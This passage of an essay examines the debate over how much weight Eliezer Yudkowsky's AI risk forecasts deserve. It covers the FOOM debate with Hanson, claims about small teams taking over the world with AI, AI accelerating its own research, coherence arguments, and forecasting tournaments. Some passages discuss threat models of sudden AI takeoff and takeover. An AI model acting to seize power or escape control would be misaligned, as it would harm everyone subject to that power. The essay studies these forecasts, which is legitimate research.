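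Gwern's own description includes enormous increases in computing power, the part Yudkowsky did not foresee. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind as capable as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and maybe on one from 1996. But the modern boom in AI began in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger neural network than had been practical before, and for years afterwards the computing power used in the biggest training runs doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky later argued that researchers needed this much computing power only because their understanding was limited. He may be right about what is possible in principle, but anyone who had relied on him in 2008 to predict where progress would come from would have been misled.

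The evidence on human knowledge is more mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his view. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without human knowledge. More general systems have depended on it, since developers first train language models on a large share of everything people have written.

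Yudkowsky also expected AIs to be so different from one another that an improvement in one would rarely help another. But most developers settled on the same basic design, the transformer, and improvements to it help with speech and images as well as text. It is less clear whether AIs can exchange what they have learned. People can merge two models that began as copies of the same one, but a commenter objected that laboratories mostly train each new model from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's view.

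Christiano and Habryka argued about team size in May 2022. Christiano thought that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008, because AI projects had grown to billion-dollar scale. Habryka answered that OpenAI had employed only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at the time of GPT-3. He thought that he and eight other smart people could probably build a leading system within two years. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had become more doubtful of that view over the past year.

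Hanson did worst on timelines. One of his methods was to ask experts how far their field had come towards human ability, then extrapolate. Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, had told him that her field had covered 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years. In 2022, Christiano tried ten of the field's letter puzzles on an OpenAI model, and it got nine right.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how fast AI would progress and on general methods, but that some of his equally important claims, about small teams and sudden takeovers, looked bad. If he had to choose, he preferred Yudkowsky's 2008 view to Hanson's. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson slightly ahead, partly because it gives a lot of weight to computing power and does not score the timelines separately. Neither verdict settles Garfinkel's question about deference, because Hanson thinks a catastrophe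 is very unlikely, which makes him a poor stand-in for other researchers on AI risk.

### What late 2026 adds

Newer evidence has strengthened Yudkowsky's position on algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, less computation than outsiders had supposed. This evidence also counts against Christiano's 2022 prediction that improvements from cleverness would keep shrinking.

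It does not make building an AI in a basement plausible again. A desktop computer doing a hundred billion operations a second would need about 30 million years to carry out 10²⁶ of them. Yudkowsky meant running a finished mind, which takes far less computation than training one, but a team has to train its AI before it can run it. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find the better algorithms.

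*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (*Fortune*, October 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026. Not all of this is for AI, but it is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a small team with a few insights could build powerful AI. It fits the investment boom that Christiano had forecast and Yudkowsky had doubted.

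The most important new evidence on abruptness comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. So AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Yudkowsky expected, and much of this is happening inside one company. But the doubling took a year or so and involved thousands of people and a great deal of hardware, which Hanson and Christiano could both have expected.

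Other developers have also stayed close behind. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. This supports Hanson's view that improvements spread, although the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. A three-month lead would matter a great deal if one company's AI began to make years of progress in a week. Nobody has seen that happen, but the current figures don't rule it out.

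Yudkowsky had changed his account before any of this. In 2021 he said that AI might reach interesting levels, even somewhat above human level, through scaling alone, without the self-improvement he had told Hanson would be necessary. He called this the kind of "weird surprise" the future produces, and now thought that AI might stay at such levels for a while before any foom began. His revised view fits the evidence better, but it also makes years of gradual progress weaker evidence against the foom he still expects.

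### The early arguments for AI risk

Garfinkel's fourth example is that Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive. Yudkowsky remembers putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thought the arguments at the time had too many gaps to support that figure, and that most of them relied on a sudden takeoff, which many researchers had since come to doubt.

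Habryka thought the arguments were sound and depended little on whether AI took a week or four years to go from human level to far beyond it. He put the probability of doom above 50 per cent, so he thought Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident. Garfinkel replied by quoting a summary Yudkowsky had written for Bryan Caplan, which lists rapid gains in capability as one of its three premises. Yudkowsky worded that premise cautiously, writing that under scenarios "more plausible than not" there is "the possibility" of AI improving very fast. A commenter pointed out that premises like this cannot establish anything with high probability.

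Gwern objected to using researchers' opinions in this way, arguing that almost nobody took the danger seriously when Yudkowsky began, and now whole institutes work on it. Some of their staff may have moved a little away from his views, but many more people have moved a long way towards them. Garfinkel replied by describing a hypothetical forecaster who, in 2020, put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50 per cent. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates, though not to anywhere near 50 per cent. They had moved towards the forecaster's view, but the forecaster had probably still been overconfident.

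The comparison is fair, but it does not show that Yudkowsky was overconfident. To count 50 per cent as a mistake, a reader must already think the risk was much lower, or at least that nobody could have known it was so high. Someone who is looking at Yudkowsky's record because they are unsure about AI risk can't learn much from this example. Garfinkel came close to saying this when he told readers who found his criticisms unfair to disregard the example.

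The same problem affects his fifth example, coherence arguments. These start from the idea that inconsistent preferences leave people worse off. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit he started with. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. In a 2016 introduction to AI risk, Yudkowsky used such arguments to suggest that a powerful AI would pursue its goals single-mindedly.

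The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that almost nothing about an AI's behaviour follows from the theorem, because any behaviour, even random twitching, maximises some utility function. Habryka agreed that the theorem was not enough by itself, but said that Yudkowsky had never claimed it was. He read Yudkowsky as arguing instead that competition and the demands of efficiency will push AI systems towards pursuing goals coherently.

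### Whether he admitted his mistakes

Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account. Yudkowsky has written essays about his early errors, but Garfinkel remembered them as explaining why Yudkowsky had been slow to worry about alignment. Garfinkel could find nothing about why Yudkowsky's predicted dates had been wrong, or what he had learned about forecasting from those mistakes.

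Habryka found part of an answer in Yudkowsky's 2021 attack on biological anchors. It includes an imaginary conversation about "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 predicted superhuman AI for 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky's character concedes that the episode is relevant, but says it would be unfair to expect probability distributions from a nineteen-year-old in 1999, because Yudkowsky had not yet told people to use them. Habryka took this as a plain admission of error. A commenter replied that Hanson had been writing about betting on scientific theories since 1990, so the idea was available before Yudkowsky promoted it.

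Habryka also thought that Garfinkel was asking for something unreasonable, because Yudkowsky has disowned the two early forecasts and can't honestly apologise for what he said in the later examples, most of which he still believes. This is a good answer for the arguments about risk and coherence, but it is less convincing for the early forecasts. Yudkowsky drew lessons about probability and embarrassment from them but did not ask whether he might again be too ready to expect the end of the world.

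### The selection problem

Garfinkel headed his list "some cherry-picked examples" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He normally disapproves of cherry-picking, even when the writer admits to it, but thought it fair here because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. This did not satisfy Habryka, who was confident that he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the movement many of Garfinkel's readers belonged to.

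If Habryka is right, the list is weak evidence. Six errors in eight large claims would be a much worse record than six in sixty. Suppose that a determined critic could compile a list this bad for nine in ten overconfident thinkers, but also for six in ten well-calibrated ones who had published as much. Finding such a list would then provide only about 0.6 bits of evidence that Yudkowsky is overconfident. Nobody has measured these rates, so the true figures could be better or worse for him. The AI researcher Richard Ngo added that the method favours people who say little, since critics have few or no errors of theirs to collect.

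Garfinkel later explained how he had chosen the examples. A few years earlier he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He picked the beliefs that came to mind first. He then dropped the claim that these were the main ones, because he realised he couldn't show it and didn't want to spend the time establishing it, and called them cherry-picked instead. The original claim would have made a stronger argument, because a person builds a career on only a few beliefs, which leaves a critic little room to choose among them.

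Garfinkel also conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's errors against Yudkowsky's long experience, so the post did not do enough to support its conclusion about deference. He said he would have made the narrower claim that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident of a fast takeoff. He would also have qualified the example about coherence arguments or left it out.

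Garfinkel kept the nanotechnology example and still thought that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He wrote that it was very unusual for someone so young to conclude that a new technology would probably kill everyone within a decade, and then to spend years working to prevent it. He found this impressive in some ways, as a sign of originality and initiative, but he did not think that made the forecast any less revealing.

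## How much weight should his opinion get?

Garfinkel concludes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk deserves no more weight than the estimates of other smart people who have long studied it, but this does not mean ignoring him. Garfinkel explained in the comments that he only wanted readers to avoid giving Yudkowsky's views "outsized weight" compared with those of the next dozen people they might consult, and to allow for the evidence that Yudkowsky's estimates tend to be too high.

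Suppose a newcomer consults thirteen people. Twelve put the risk at 10 per cent, and Yudkowsky puts it at 99. The plain average is about 17 per cent, or 15 if the newcomer lowers Yudkowsky's figure to 80. If he counts as much as the other twelve combined, the average is about 55. Garfinkel's advice leaves Yudkowsky some influence, but much less than many newcomers seemed to be giving him.

Garfinkel thought averaging informed people's estimates was better than following one person's, though still far from ideal. Some people deserve more weight than others, and the average may be too high because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend years studying it.

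He chose equal weight because he thought Yudkowsky's mixed record at least cancelled out his long experience, but he later admitted that he had not properly defended this step. The six examples give some reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but we can't tell from them how many failed forecasts would offset twenty years of work on a subject.

### Originality and calibration

Ngo called the equal-weight conclusion "transparently false". He agreed that many people relied on Yudkowsky too much and that there was a good case for thinking him overconfident. But he ranked Yudkowsky among the best few thinkers in the world on a very hard topic, and thought that most people with a cleaner record had never made any big claims. For someone breaking new ground, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that the arguments for AI risk are now so familiar that it is hard to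 appreciate how much worse others would have been at inventing them. Ngo wanted readers to defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, while correcting for his overconfidence.

Garfinkel replied that whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative is a separate question from whether his credences deserve unusual weight. The imaginary forecaster in Garfinkel's nuclear war example might have had valuable insights that everyone else had missed, but no good reason to put the chance of war at 50 per cent. Garfinkel also thought his community had already settled whether to take AI risk seriously, and still needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

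He later compared Yudkowsky to the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory. That person is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. A pioneer has had the most time to think about an idea, but may have grown attached to it, or may have accepted it early because they believe things on thin evidence. Sceptics who later came to accept the idea have at least shown that they can change their minds.

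Some commenters brought up Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in its own branch of reality, was obviously correct. Yudkowsky is not a physicist, but a former professional physicist said that they and Yudkowsky always reached the same conclusions, even where specialists were confused. Christiano also broadly agreed with him, but thought him overconfident for comparing many-worlds to the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Astronomers would still be right about the Sun even if physicists turned out to be deeply wrong about quantum mechanics. Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had misdescribed his opponents' beliefs, which he called a recurring fault. No experiment has settled the question, so the claim doesn't count for or against Yudkowsky's forecasting record. But Christiano's assessment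 is close to Ngo's advice to take the argument seriously and discount the certainty.

That advice is hard to apply to a number. Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky may be stating his inside view, while others state their all-things-considered views. A reader can't distinguish this from poor calibration or tell how much to adjust the number.

### Ngo and Shah on what the weight changes

Rohin Shah thought Ngo's advice suited researchers, who are looking for ideas, better than people who have to make decisions now. A funder deciding whether to move nearly all its pandemic money to AI needs a probability. Ngo answered that even if Yudkowsky's credences were twice as high as they should be, the error would rarely change a grant decision, because everything else about such grants is so uncertain.

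Shah thought the factor was often far larger than two. As in Garfinkel's example, the long-run value of work against pandemics has to be multiplied by the chance that humanity survives AI.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Chance of surviving AI | Long-run value of pandemic work falls |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2-fold |
| 95% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 10,000-fold |

Shah had heard the 99.99 per cent figure second-hand. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was less extreme, and another participant suggested that it was about 95 per cent and that the higher figure applied only if there were no "miracles". At 95 per cent, pandemic work is still worth only a tenth as much as it is at 50 per cent.

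Ngo replied with a sum of his own, about whether to fund an organisation that would help Yudkowsky do more work. He assumed that its value depended mainly on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few key claims, to which Yudkowsky gave 90 per cent and Ngo 10. A funder who trusted one of them completely would value the organisation nine times as highly as a funder who trusted only the other. But nobody in the argument was proposing that. Ngo's own proposal was to halve Yudkowsky's 90 per cent for overconfidence, give the result 30 per cent of the weight, and give the other 70 per cent to researchers who agreed with Ngo:

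0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

Treating Yudkowsky like any other researcher gives roughly 0.1, so the two policies differ by a factor of about two.

The results differ mainly because Shah compared believing one person completely with believing another completely, while Ngo mixed their views. Mixing shrinks Shah's discount too. If a funder gives 30 per cent of the weight to someone who expects doom with 95 per cent probability, and the rest to someone who says 50, the chance of survival is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.365. Pandemic work is then worth about a quarter less than it would be at 50 per cent. Raising the 95 to 99.99 increases the loss only to 30 per cent, because 70 per cent of the weight still goes to the person who says 50. The discount becomes large only if the funder defers almost completely. With 90 per cent of the weight on the pessimist's 95 per cent, the value falls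 to about a fifth. Shah had people like this in mind, because he thought that if he had no expertise of his own, he would be inclined to give Yudkowsky's actual views a lot of weight, without correcting them.

Mixing opinions gives less protection when one person thinks an action is enormously valuable. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky believed he could cut the risk by perhaps 10 percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, while all other alignment research, fully funded, could cut it by no more than 0.01. A funder who gave this opinion 30 per cent of the weight would still expect helping Yudkowsky to cut the risk by 3 points, even if everyone else expected it to achieve nothing. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much, but Ngo's own calculation left out the size of the benefit. Shah compared this to judging a deworming charity by how likely its supporters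 are to be right. If one person puts that likelihood at 70 per cent and another at 50, the ratio of 1.4 doesn't measure how much good deworming does.

### Bargaining instead of averaging

Ngo admitted that his first arguments had been messy, and three weeks later he published a fuller theory in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He argues that someone who can't reconcile two worldviews should work out what each recommends, then combine the recommendations. He thinks the usual method, averaging the probabilities first, throws away information.

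His example is a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. In a version with numbers added, one adviser gives her a 90 per cent chance of getting in but only a 10 per cent chance of being happy there, and a second adviser reverses the figures. Both think she has a 9 per cent chance of getting in and being happy. If she averages their answers to each question separately, she gets 50 per cent for admission and 50 per cent for happiness, which gives a 25 per cent chance of getting in and being happy. She ends up far more hopeful than either adviser, although both would have told her not to put much effort into applying.

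Ngo suggests imagining a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, and worldviews whose advice has proved more useful get more votes. Delegates use their votes on the decisions that matter most to them and give way on the rest. He thought Yudkowsky's delegate would get a share of the teaching time for the most promising new researchers, but would not take all the money for pandemics. No delegate could take over every decision just by claiming that its stakes were astronomically high.

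Forecasting records still count in this system, but only as a sign of whose advice is good. Calibration matters less, because someone who is 90 per cent sure of a danger and someone who is 50 per cent sure may recommend the same work. Ngo gives more credit for predictions that were new and pointed in the right direction. He notes that a person who never believes extreme claims will nearly always be right, but the harm from missing one opportunity or disaster could outweigh the benefit of all the correct answers.

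Ngo concedes that some choices allow no compromise, and that there is less evidence about how well people's advice works out than about how well they predict. He also concedes that the delegates would have to understand one another to bargain well, which is the work the method was meant to avoid. He thinks people can manage rough versions anyway, for example by splitting a budget.

Shah accepted bargaining as a reasonable model but thought the weights would still matter a great deal, since cutting someone's share from 50 to 30 per cent moves a fifth of the resources. He and Ngo also disagreed about how to set the weights. Each scored several indicators out of ten for how well they predict a person's future impact. Shah gave 3 to stated beliefs and 2 to the coherence of a worldview, while Ngo gave coherence 5 and well-calibrated credences no more than 2. These scores are guesses, but they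 explain much of the quarrel over Garfinkel's post, because a list of overconfident predictions counts for more on Shah's scale than on Ngo's.

Ngo's theory works best for a community with many people and projects to divide up. It is less convincing when confidence changes which action is best, as in the choice between AI and pandemics. Someone who puts the chance of doom from AI at 50 per cent may think both causes deserve money, but at 99.99 per cent they would see almost no long-run reason to fund pandemic work.

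### Other ways to share out the weight

Kokotajlo rated Yudkowsky higher than most other participants did. He first said that from about 2004 to 2014 Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to listen to on AGI, then decided Bostrom had probably been slightly better. For later years he still put Yudkowsky in the top ten. He compared Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb years before others but expected the Nazis to win the war. Even so, Kokotajlo advised readers to move towards Yudkowsky's credences without adopting them, and to think "we're probably doomed" rather than "99 per cent". He also advised against deferring to Yudkowsky's criticisms of other people, because he didn't think Yudkowsky understood their positions well.

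Bensinger wanted people to defer much less in general, but to give Yudkowsky a larger share of the deference that remained. Together, these changes could leave him with less influence than he has now. Other commenters went further and said that nobody's credibility should replace an argument. Garfinkel agreed that the more someone has studied the arguments, the less they need track records. The commenters' advice is good for people with time to study the arguments, but it does not help a funder who has to decide this month.

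Some commenters preferred to defer to a portfolio of experts, and argued that anyone who follows an outlier needs a reason to think he will be more accurate than the experts' combined view. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky is not alone, since Soares came to the field much later and reached a similar estimate for similar reasons. Another doubted that Soares's agreement was much independent evidence, because someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky would have been unlikely to become head of MIRI.

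Deference can also misdirect people's work, even when it doesn't change their probabilities. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on extinction risk from AGI, but says deference to him led many researchers to make the same mistake of putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AGI. When people asked Benson-Tilsen in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave them a long chain of reasons. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting and he knew maths. He suggests that people say when they are deferring, so that listeners can question Yudkowsky's opinion instead of an apparent consensus.

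In the comments, Wei Dai, another long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to the praise. He thought some of Yudkowsky's strategic choices had been obvious mistakes even at the time, including the plan for a small team to win the race to AGI and also make it safe. Dai thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to a strategy, but that people had been wrong to trust him to choose one. If Dai is right, correcting for overconfidence is not enough, because the general direction Ngo would have people follow can also be wrong.

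### The argument over modesty

Epistemic modesty is the policy of moving one's beliefs towards those of other people who are as well placed to judge. *Epistemic deference* points out that someone who picks a single authority and ignores everyone else is deferential but not modest. A newcomer who adopts Yudkowsky's 99 per cent estimate is doing this.

Gregory Lewis argued for a strong form of modesty in his 2017 essay "In defence of epistemic modesty". If two equally careful people add up the same bill and get different totals, neither has a good reason to favour their own total just because it is theirs. Lewis applies this to virtually all beliefs. He asks people to keep track of both their inside view and their all-things-considered view, and to act on the second. Ngo objects that people would then almost never base an important decision on their own opinion, which Lewis accepts. Ngo also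 fears that everyone will end up deferring to opinions that others formed by deferring.

Yudkowsky argued the opposite in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also published in 2017. He thinks whether an outsider can know better than the experts depends on the incentives. Short-term share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it. But nobody gets rich by noticing that a central bank has set the wrong policy. Yudkowsky believed he had correctly spotted such a mistake by the Bank of Japan. He adds that modest people still have to use their own judgement to decide whose opinions count. To keep outsiders honest, he tells them to run experiments, place bets and admit when they are wrong.

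Yudkowsky's argument gives some reason to doubt the consensus on AI risk, because nobody can profit from correctly predicting extinction, but it doesn't help us choose between dissenters. His own safeguard is also hard to apply here, because he and Christiano found so little to bet on. Lewis's approach has a different problem, which is that groups that all look qualified give very different averages.

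The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, a gap that months of argument did little to close.

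In 2025 the institute published a follow-up that scored the near-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent. For an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, Yudkowsky's 16 per cent would have beaten the superforecasters by about 2.8 bits and the experts by 0.9, although this is a single question and he gave his figure months before they gave theirs. The superforecasters' errors are a reason to be wary of using their 0.38 per cent as a neutral starting point.

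But the follow-up found no clear link between how accurately people forecast the near-term questions and how much they worried about long-term risk from AI. A newcomer who deferred to the most accurate forecasters would still have found them divided about extinction.
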